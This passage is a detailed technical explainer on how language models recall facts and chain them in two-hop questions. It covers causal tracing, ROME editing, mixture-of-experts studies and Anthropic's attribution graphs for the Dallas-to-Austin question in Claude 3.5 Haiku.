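1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and predicts "Apple". The researchers save every activation.
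2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of "Beats" and "Music". The model no longer knows which company the prompt is about, and the probability of "Apple" falls.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, $h$, and let the model continue from there.

If $P$ is the probability of the correct answer, the effects are

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

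$$\text{indirect effect of } h = P_{\text{restored } h} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows, the noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.47 percent. Restoring the residual stream at one position and layer recovered a good part of the loss. The strongest early site was the last token of the subject ("Music" in this prompt) at layer 15 of 48, with an average indirect effect of 8.7 percentage points. An appendix gives the restored probability there as 15.0 percent, which would make the effect about 6.5 points. There was a second site in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there.

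Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. Near the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. They also restored an early state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. The restored state lost its effect, but it kept its effect when they held the attention outputs instead. This is good evidence that the early state matters because of what later MLPs do with it.

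But each of those peaks comes from restoring ten consecutive layers. Restoring one layer's MLP output usually did almost nothing, so even in GPT-2 XL no single layer supplied the fact. The averages also hide exceptions such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player", presumably because the first word is enough to identify Microsoft.

### From "Beats Music" to "Apple" in three stages

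Tracing finds activations that contain enough information to restore an answer. It doesn't follow the information from there to the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this by cutting connections, and arrived at an account with three stages:

1. Early MLPs enrich the subject. At "Music", they add many properties associated with Beats Music to the residual stream. This position can't see the words "is owned by", which come later, so the MLPs have no way to select the owner alone.
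2. Attention brings the relation, "owned", to the last position, "by".
3. In the upper layers, heads at "by" read the enriched subject and write "Apple".

To find whether the subject or the relation reaches the last position first, Geva and colleagues prevented that position from attending to chosen words in a few consecutive layers at a time. They used about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 percent at earlier layers, so the relation arrives first. Part of the drop is unrelated to factual recall, because these models predict less accurately whenever they can't attend to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When the last position could still attend to the first token, blocking the subject reduced the probability by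 up to 40 percent, and the order stayed the same.

For the first stage, they applied the logit lens at the last subject token and counted how many of the resulting top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut it by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for switching off attention. In the Beats Music example, one of the most active units in layer 20 writes a vector whose top tokens include "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud". The researchers picked such units by hand, and a list of associated words isn't quite the same as knowledge of which company owns Beats Music.

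In the third stage, the top token of an attention sublayer's output at the last position matched the model's final answer in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of queries in GPT-2, compared with 31.3 percent for MLPs. When attention produced the answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a logit lens reading of the subject position, so the attention heads do more than copy the subject's most prominent property.

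For a chain of facts, this account places the first lookup in early layers at the subject, and the selection of an answer in late layers at the end of the prompt. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) divides recall in Llama 2 7B into four stages. The first two occur at the subject and agree with this account, but in the last two, MLPs and heads at the relation and last positions also do some lookups.

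### Attention heads that store facts

The work that established the three stages also shows that the simple division of labour fails, because some attention heads store facts themselves. Geva and colleagues multiplied the initial vectors of subject tokens by the $W_{OV}$ matrix of individual heads and checked whether the correct answer was among the ten output tokens this favoured most. The test bypasses the MLPs, so a correct answer must come from the head's own weights. At least one head passed in 30.2 percent of the cases where attention had produced the answer in GPT-2, and in 39.3 percent of such cases in GPT-J. A head in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple". Another in layer 36 pairs "Korean" with "Seoul" and "Norwegian" with "Oslo", along with hundreds of similar associations.

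The heads still depend on the MLPs. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's enriched residual stream with the one from an early layer, the share of queries for which attention produced the answer fell by up to half. The test is also approximate, because heads in upper layers never read raw token vectors when the model runs. Most likely, MLPs and heads both hold parts of the mapping from subject to answer.

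This complicates the layered account more than it refutes it. The toy model with swapped layers failed because it stored a needed fact only in an early layer. But an attention head in layer 36 that can map a country to its capital could perform the second hop of a question long after the early MLPs have run.

### Weak signals that add up

The three-stage account suggests that one head finds the one right property. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something less tidy in Pythia-2.8b, an open model. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of component write to the last position, and each contributes to "Italy":

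- Subject heads read the Colosseum and promote facts about it, including "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read "country" and promote many countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads read both.
- MLPs at the last position also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

The answer wins because it is on both lists. With invented scores for three tokens, the sum might look like this:

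| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Either head alone would give "Italy" a probability of 47 percent after softmax, the same as a wrong answer. Together they give it 79 percent. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding one point if it is even, adding another if it is divisible by 3, and then subtracting 1.5, so that only multiples of 6 score above zero.

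The best evidence that the signals are independent is that subject heads promote facts the prompt doesn't ask for. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from prompts about other subjects, performance didn't fall on average, so those heads can't have been carrying information about the subject. However, the researchers used only a few hand-written prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Early results also suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

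Chughtai and colleagues suspect that models tend to add because adding needs fewer sequential steps. If they are right, this weakens one argument for the layered account, since a model that can combine shallow guesses has less need to compute an intermediate result and build on it. Even when a model adds, its subject heads read properties that earlier MLPs have written, so adding replaces the selection in stage three but not the enrichment.

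### Inside the lookup

None of this explains how an early MLP gets from the tokens of a name to a property. A Google DeepMind team tried to find out using a very simple task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, in a series of posts that begins with *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023). From a pretrained language model, they isolated five MLP layers that take in the combined tokens of an athlete's name and produce a vector from which a linear classifier can predict the sport. The predictions were correct for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes.

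They then tried to explain the computation unit by unit and, by their own judgement, mostly failed, ruling out some simple hypotheses but finding no readable procedure. This failure doesn't count against the claim that MLPs do the recalling, which the 86 percent figure rather supports, but it does limit what "key-value memory" explains. A table of unrelated facts has no rule to discover, and if each fact occupies many units that also serve other facts, there may be no intermediate steps that a person would recognise.

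Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) have since taken the opposite approach in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, constructing MLPs that store a given set of facts. This shows that an MLP can store facts, but they say it is still unclear how trained models do so.

### Newer models and mixtures of experts

The two sites that tracing found in GPT-2 XL also appear in every language model tested in *Too Late to Recall* (2025): early layers at the tokens that name the subject, and middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which also accept images, have the same two sites when a picture of the subject replaces its name.

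The evidence is less clear about which sublayer is responsible for the early stage of recall. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT models but finds that recall in Qwen models is concentrated more in attention. *Too Late to Recall* reports that both attention and MLP sublayers are involved at the early site. The claim about where and when recall happens therefore generalises better than the claim that MLPs perform it.

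Many recent models replace the single MLP in a layer with a mixture of experts, which has many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. If each fact were stored in a specific place, that place might be a particular expert. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, looked for such experts at the last position of the prompt. They corrupted the subject, as in causal tracing, and measured how much restoring an expert's output widened the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. For each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert and another 128 to test the choice.

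| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts used per token | 8 of 128 | 2 of 8 |
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Gain from restoring the whole MLP sublayer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Gain from restoring the chosen expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Chosen expert minus other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than its partner, and only the pair that the router had selected had a distinctive effect, 0.30 higher than that of random pairs. Even in Qwen3, restoring the expert gave only a partial recovery and never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

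The Qwen3 result is also relevant to the additive account. In Pythia, MLPs at the last position promoted every country about equally. Lu and colleagues add the difference between an expert's clean and corrupted outputs. The two runs differ only in the noise on the subject, so a contribution that depended only on the relation should mostly cancel out. Swapping in the difference from another fact removed the benefit (−0.03 instead of +0.46), so this expert's output depends on the subject. That fits better with the late lookups that Yu and colleagues describe. But the experiment covers only the last position, so it doesn't test how experts enrich the subject earlier.

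Experiments that remove experts also suggest that models have spare capacity. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) switches off the experts that a model selects most often for a type of fact, then scores how high the right answer ranks, with 1 meaning always first. For capitals of countries, removing ten experts lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.93 in Mixtral, from 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE, and from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen 1.5-MoE. The experts selected most often may not be the ones that store the fact, so these figures may understate how much a few experts matter.

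### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues offered a second kind of evidence for their account. If a mid-layer MLP stores the fact, changing that MLP's weights should change the fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key vector $k$ into a value $Wk$. The new key $k_*$ is the average activation inside the MLP at the last token of the subject's name. The new value $v_*$ is a vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then sets

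$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from ordinary text, records which keys are common, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect on those keys so that other memories change as little as possible. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time on a standard set of 10,000 facts.

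Results from editing other layers weaken that apparent confirmation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly and compared, for each fact, how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked there. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, the two should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME at layer 6 worked even for facts that tracing placed around layers 16 to 20.

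ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. They repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact, and success varied much more. Even then, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percent of the variation. It explained the most when the task was to force the right answer out of a corrupted subject, which is nearly what tracing itself does.

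They conclude that tracing finds where information about the answer is present during a forward pass, while editing finds where a change can override it. Because every sublayer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition at layer 6 can outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute. On this view, tracing's main result, the importance of the last subject token, still holds, but successful edits are no longer evidence that a fact was stored where the edit was made.

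Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer a more specific explanation from newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They look for a path of layers that is enough to process the subject, but loses the answer if any layer is removed. In their example, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they feed the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel" directly into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8. In the skipped layers, they substitute activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German" rather than "English", those layers weren't needed for the answer.

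For most facts this path ended in the early to middle layers, as in GPT-2, but it included more than one layer and often skipped some. Most facts also had at least one longer, deeper alternative path that the model doesn't rely on in a normal run. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds at any step the computation has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. Their results also mean that if switching off a layer has no effect, that is weak evidence that the layer plays no part, since another path may have taken over. If one hop takes several layers, a model can fit fewer hops in sequence than its number of layers suggests.

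Edited facts also work poorly in multi-step reasoning. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used ROME to change facts in GPT-2 XL. The model gave the new answer to 61.5 percent of direct questions, but answered only 12.5 percent of questions that needed the new fact as part of two to four hops. The model's weakness doesn't fully explain the low score, because it answered 49 percent of the multi-hop questions when Zhao and colleagues instead adjusted the components that were active during such a question.

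One possible reason is that ROME derives its key from text that names the subject. In the second hop of a chain, the subject is the bridge entity, which the prompt never names. The model may not have inferred the bridge entity by the edited layer.

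## Two stored facts in Claude 3.5 Haiku: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Testing whether a model infers a bridge entity requires finding that entity inside the model while it answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model predicts "Austin" with 98 percent probability. The researchers found an intermediate representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a route from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

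### Replacing the MLPs with a transcoder

Single MLP units are hard to interpret, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, replaces the MLPs with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce their outputs. The transcoder's units, called features, far outnumber the MLPs' own, and the training penalises having many active at once. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. A person can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

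Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

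JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ holds the patterns that features match, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that features in layer $\ell'$ write into layer $\ell$.

The imitation is far from perfect. For Haiku the reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. In a smaller 18-layer model the error was 11.5 percent, and even there, running the model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs gave the original top token on only half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.)

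To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms for whatever the transcoder missed. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

### From features to an attribution graph

With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$, and the total input $h_t$, are

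$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all direct connections from the source to the target, whether they stay at one position or pass through attention heads. An attribution graph shows every contribution as an arrow between nodes, which are features, input tokens, error terms and candidate next tokens.

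A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only those with a substantial influence on the output. They take the absolute value of each arrow, rescale the values so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and multiply along paths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Dallas feature supplies 80 percent of the input to a Texas feature, which supplies half the input to a feature promoting "Austin", which in turn supplies half the input to the output "Austin". The influence of Dallas along this path is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. If Dallas also supplies 10 percent of the input to the "Austin" feature directly, that shorter path adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. For the matrix $\tilde{A}$ of rescaled arrows, the sum over paths of every length is

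$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I$$

By default, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and the researchers group those that play the same role by hand.

### The graph for the Dallas question

Two of the groups respond to the words "Dallas" and "state". Lindsey and colleagues describe four others:

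- **Capital.** Some features respond to the exact word "capital". Others respond to the idea, and activate on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province.
- **Say a capital.** These features promote the names of capitals as the next word. One promotes various US state capitals, and another often activates just before the name of a country's capital.
- **Texas.** These respond to various subjects connected with the state, such as its law and government, but not to Dallas or Austin in particular.
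- **Say Austin.** These promote the token "Austin". One activates on texts about landmarks in central Texas.

In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some contribution from "state". Separately, "capital" activates "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features then promote "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin". An arrow also runs directly from the Dallas features to "say Austin".

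The direct contributions to "Austin" resemble the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. The Texas features promote things associated with Texas, the "say a capital" features promote capitals, and both promote Austin. The "say Austin" features look more like the second MLP unit in the toy model, which needed both inputs. So the second hop seems to combine addition with a lookup, and only the lookup requires a further MLP.

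The graph also fits the claim about order, since arrows between features run only from earlier layers to later ones, but it is a poor guide to how many layers each step takes. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with one whose features each write to a single layer, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The single-layer version showed a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in layer 1 and also hid a stretch in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. In principle, the direct arrow from Dallas to "say Austin" could also be a longer chain that the transcoder compressed.

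### Suppressing and exchanging Texas

The graph describes the replacement model, so its account of Haiku is a hypothesis. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features in Haiku itself, having fixed the labels and groups beforehand. They first suppressed one group at a time by setting its activations to −2 times their normal values. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the resulting predictions:

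| Group suppressed | Predictions for the next token |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| State | Austin 91% |
| Texas | no token above 11%; Austin 6% |
| Capital | Texas 66% |
| Say a capital | Texas 76%, Austin 1% |

Most of these results match what the graph predicts. Without the Dallas features, the model still names a state capital, but the wrong one. It names the state instead when the "capital" or "say a capital" features are removed. This second result also makes it unlikely that the Texas features simply represent the answer in another form, because on their own they lead to "Texas" rather than "Austin".

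Suppressing "state" made surprisingly little difference. The toy model's Texas unit required both "Dallas" and "state wanted", but Haiku seems to retrieve Texas largely because "Dallas" is in the prompt. This resembles the enrichment stage in single-fact recall, which doesn't depend on the question either.

The drop from 98 to 6 percent when Texas is suppressed suggests that the direct route can't produce the answer alone. But besides removing Texas, a factor of −2 also pushes the model away from anything associated with Texas, probably including Austin, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on either route.

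The exchanges are stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues ran a matching prompt about another place, such as "the state containing Oakland", and noted which features took the role of the Texas group. They then suppressed Texas in the Dallas prompt and activated those features in its place:

| Place in the matching prompt | Features inserted | Strength | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
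| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

In each case the model answered with the capital of the inserted place, even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". A second hop should produce this result, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The Dallas features also stayed active throughout, so the direct route was too weak to outweigh the new bridge entity.

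The places outside the United States needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because their features fit less naturally into a circuit for US states. They may also fit the prompt less well, since it asks for the capital of a state. A model that answers "Constantinople" to a question about the state containing Dallas is using the inserted features, but they were set to eight times their normal activation, so the answer shows only that the second hop can work this way, not that it usually does.

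The researchers also measured how suppressing one group affected the others. When they suppressed Texas, for example, "say Austin" fell to about a fifth of its normal activation. These figures are weaker evidence than the predictions. The method applies a change over a range of layers and blocks knock-on effects within that range, so some of the effects it measures there agree with the graph by construction. Ameisen and colleagues also typically try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect.

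### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph with frozen attention shows what information moved between positions, but not why a head attended to a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the induction prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction. It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is what made induction heads interesting.

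The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features at option B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

On the layered account, one layer's result can also change a later head's query, and therefore which positions that head attends to. The Dallas experiment can't test this because both the graph and the intervention method hold attention fixed, so heads read from the same positions whether the model represents Texas or California. The exchanges do support the part of the account in which later MLPs build on earlier retrieval.

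The method doesn't show how attention is directed, though this may matter less for this question than for others. Lindsey and colleagues report that their pruned graphs often have nodes at every layer of the last position but only at early layers of the preceding ones. This suggests that attention often brings in the needed information early, and that the remaining computation happens at the last position. If that holds in the Dallas case, most of the second hop could happen at "is" without another search of the prompt. But the method's limitation might also make attention look less important than it is.

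### Error terms and the choice of examples

Error terms are a different kind of gap. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path that reaches one can't be followed back any further. They contribute significantly even to the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. In one of the worst cases, a user asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

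The graphs predict the effects of interventions less accurately as those effects pass through more layers. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A two-hop chain is therefore much easier to verify than a five-hop one. Lindsey and colleagues list long internal reasoning chains among the cases where their method fails, along with obscure entities and prompts longer than about a hundred tokens.

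"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and it calls its published examples a biased sample. A graph can fail because the transcoder lacks the right features, so this fraction doesn't measure how often the model reasons in steps. The Dallas result shows that Haiku can use a bridge entity, but not how often it does. The later Anthropic experiment that exchanged "spider" for "ant" is a better guide to frequency because it covered 50 two-hop questions.

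### Later work on these gaps

Anthropic has since released an open-source circuit-tracing library, and other researchers have worked on particular weaknesses in the method, such as sorting features by hand, which is slow and subjective. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates much of this sorting and tests the result on several prompts, including the Dallas and Oakland questions. When the city changed, early-layer features carried over in 64 percent of cases. These features were at layer 6.3 on average, while those that promote a particular output were at layer 16.4. This agrees with the general direction of the Dallas graph, from the meaning of the question towards a specific word, but it doesn't isolate the bridge entity.

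Attention has proved harder to explain. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces both the attention and MLP sublayers with sparse units that are easier to interpret. It then finds which pairs of query-side and key-side features contribute most to an attention score. In a two-layer transformer, this gave a clear graph for induction, including the step that is missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph. The model was too small to show anything more interesting, so the method has not yet explained how a model answers a question like the Dallas one.

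*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90 percent of the attribution between features. In one example, five heads accounted for 80 percent of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the original. This makes the heads that carry a connection much easier to find, but it doesn't explain why they attend where they do. The extra training also changes the model, so a circuit found in the sparse version might differ from the one in the original.

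Freezing attention was still common in mid-2026. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, treats attention patterns as constants and leaves explaining them to future work.

### A hundred two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large

The Dallas study examines one question in detail. In their work on edited facts, Zhao and colleagues also analyzed unedited models, looking for the components of GPT-2 Large that mattered across 100 two-hop questions. They paired each question with one about a different subject. For example, they paired a prompt asking who leads Fernando Santos's country of citizenship with the same prompt about Lionel Messi. They then used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the difference in the model's output, which takes much less computation than patching every connection.

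Three groups of the model's 36 layers stood out. In layers 0 to 10, most of the contribution came from MLPs, as in single-fact recall. A second cluster of MLPs contributed around layers 17 to 22. In layers 29 to 35, both attention heads and MLPs contributed strongly.

The layered account would place another lookup in the second cluster, after the model has found the bridge entity. Zhao and colleagues say only that the cluster may reflect this kind of processing. They also compared one two-hop question, leading from the game *Crysis 2* through its developer Crytek to "English", with the one-hop question that starts from Crytek. The components active only for the two-hop question were concentrated in the middle and late layers. This is a reasonable sign of extra processing in deeper layers, but it comes from one example.

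To see what individual heads do, they restored one head's clean output in the run on the changed question. If $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the answer to the changed question, the share of the difference that a head $c$ recovers is

$$\mathrm{IE}(c) = \frac{m_{\text{restored } c} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

They calculated this separately for the bridge entity and the final answer. Of 720 heads, 54 recovered at least 1 percent of one or the other. Fourteen mattered more than twice as much for the bridge entity as for the final answer, with a median layer of 23, and nine showed the reverse, with a median layer of 31. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.016). The other 31 contributed to both, so the two hops don't use cleanly separate sets of layers.

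For these figures, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on the bridge entity with a separate one-hop question, such as one asking for Santos's country of citizenship. The "bridge" heads are therefore heads that help the model state Portugal as an answer, and they may not do the same work when Portugal is only a step towards the name of its head of state. The comparison does suggest that GPT-2 Large tends to finish a one-hop answer several layers before a two-hop one, which fits the claim that harder questions use more layers.

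## When the first step finishes too late: "the spouse of the performer of Imagine"

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts covering 52 combinations of relations. One example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. The researchers tested for small changes in the expected direction, so the models didn't have to answer correctly.

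### Testing each hop separately

For the first hop, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the model recalls Stevie Wonder at the end of the phrase that describes him. Their entity recall score applies the logit lens to the residual stream $x^l$ at that position and takes the log probability of the first token of his name:

$$\mathrm{EntRec}^l = \log\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x^l)\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

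Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. They compared this score with the score for the same name in a prompt about someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model works out who the phrase describes, the original prompt should score higher. By chance, it would score higher half the time.

When the song was changed, the original prompt scored higher than the changed one in 71 percent of cases at the best layer of the 7B model and 78 percent in the 70B model. When the relation was changed, the figures were 63 and 76 percent.

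For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt, $p_2$, with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", $p_1$. The consistency score is

$$\mathrm{CnstScore} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the two distributions favour the same tokens. They then calculated whether a tiny push to $x^l$, in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, would also raise consistency. It did for 64 percent of prompts in the 7B model, 65 percent in the 13B model and 61 percent in the 70B model. A model with random weights gave 50 percent. Larger models therefore got better at the first hop but not at the second.

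Both tests succeeded for up to 46 percent of prompts in the 7B model, against 25 percent by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71 and 64 percent would both succeed about 45 percent of the time, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. Results also varied widely between types of question. For prompts about the leader of the country with a given national anthem, stronger recall of the country improved consistency more than 80 percent of the time in all three models.

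The second test records only the direction of a change, so a tiny effect on the output counts as much as one large enough to change the answer. In the 7B model, the first-hop measure also peaked at the last layer, so no later attention head could read the result. But the logit lens often misses what early layers represent, so the model may have recalled Stevie Wonder much sooner.

### Where each hop happens

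In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes instead. They built 82,020 two-hop questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They excluded questions that a model could answer through a shortcut, so they dropped this one if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

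For each of six models, they then sampled between 172 and 656 successes and a similar number of failures. In a failure, the model answers each hop correctly on its own but gets the two-hop question wrong. Such failures are common. Using a different set of questions, Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B failed on 420 of the 1,029 two-hop questions for which it knew both facts.

Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at the last token of the subject, "Imagine", in 41 to 78 percent of cases. Biran and colleagues tested whether information then moved to the last token of the prompt. They blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and looked for the bridge entity at the last token with both Patchscopes and the logit lens. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 71 to 97 percent of cases. The table gives the average layer at which each stage first appeared,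 first for successes and then for failures.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity at the subject | Transfer to the last token | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
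| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

In the successful cases, the average order of the stages in all six models matches the layered account's prediction. Individual cases can differ. Liu and colleagues found that in 37 percent of the two-hop questions they could compare in Llama 3 8B, the answer was readable before the bridge entity, and the share was higher for longer chains.

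The second hop also seems to involve a lookup by MLPs. When any of the six models answered correctly, the top token at the last position matched the prediction more often in an MLP's output than in an attention sublayer's. In Llama 2 13B, the rates were 68.5 percent for MLPs and 28.8 percent for attention. In single-fact recall in GPT-2, attention had produced the answer more often than MLPs.

Biran and colleagues suggest that failures occur because the model identifies John Lennon too late. If only early layers store the fact about his spouse, the remaining layers can't retrieve it, which is what happened in the toy model with swapped layers. Their measurements only partly support this. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in failures than in successes, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

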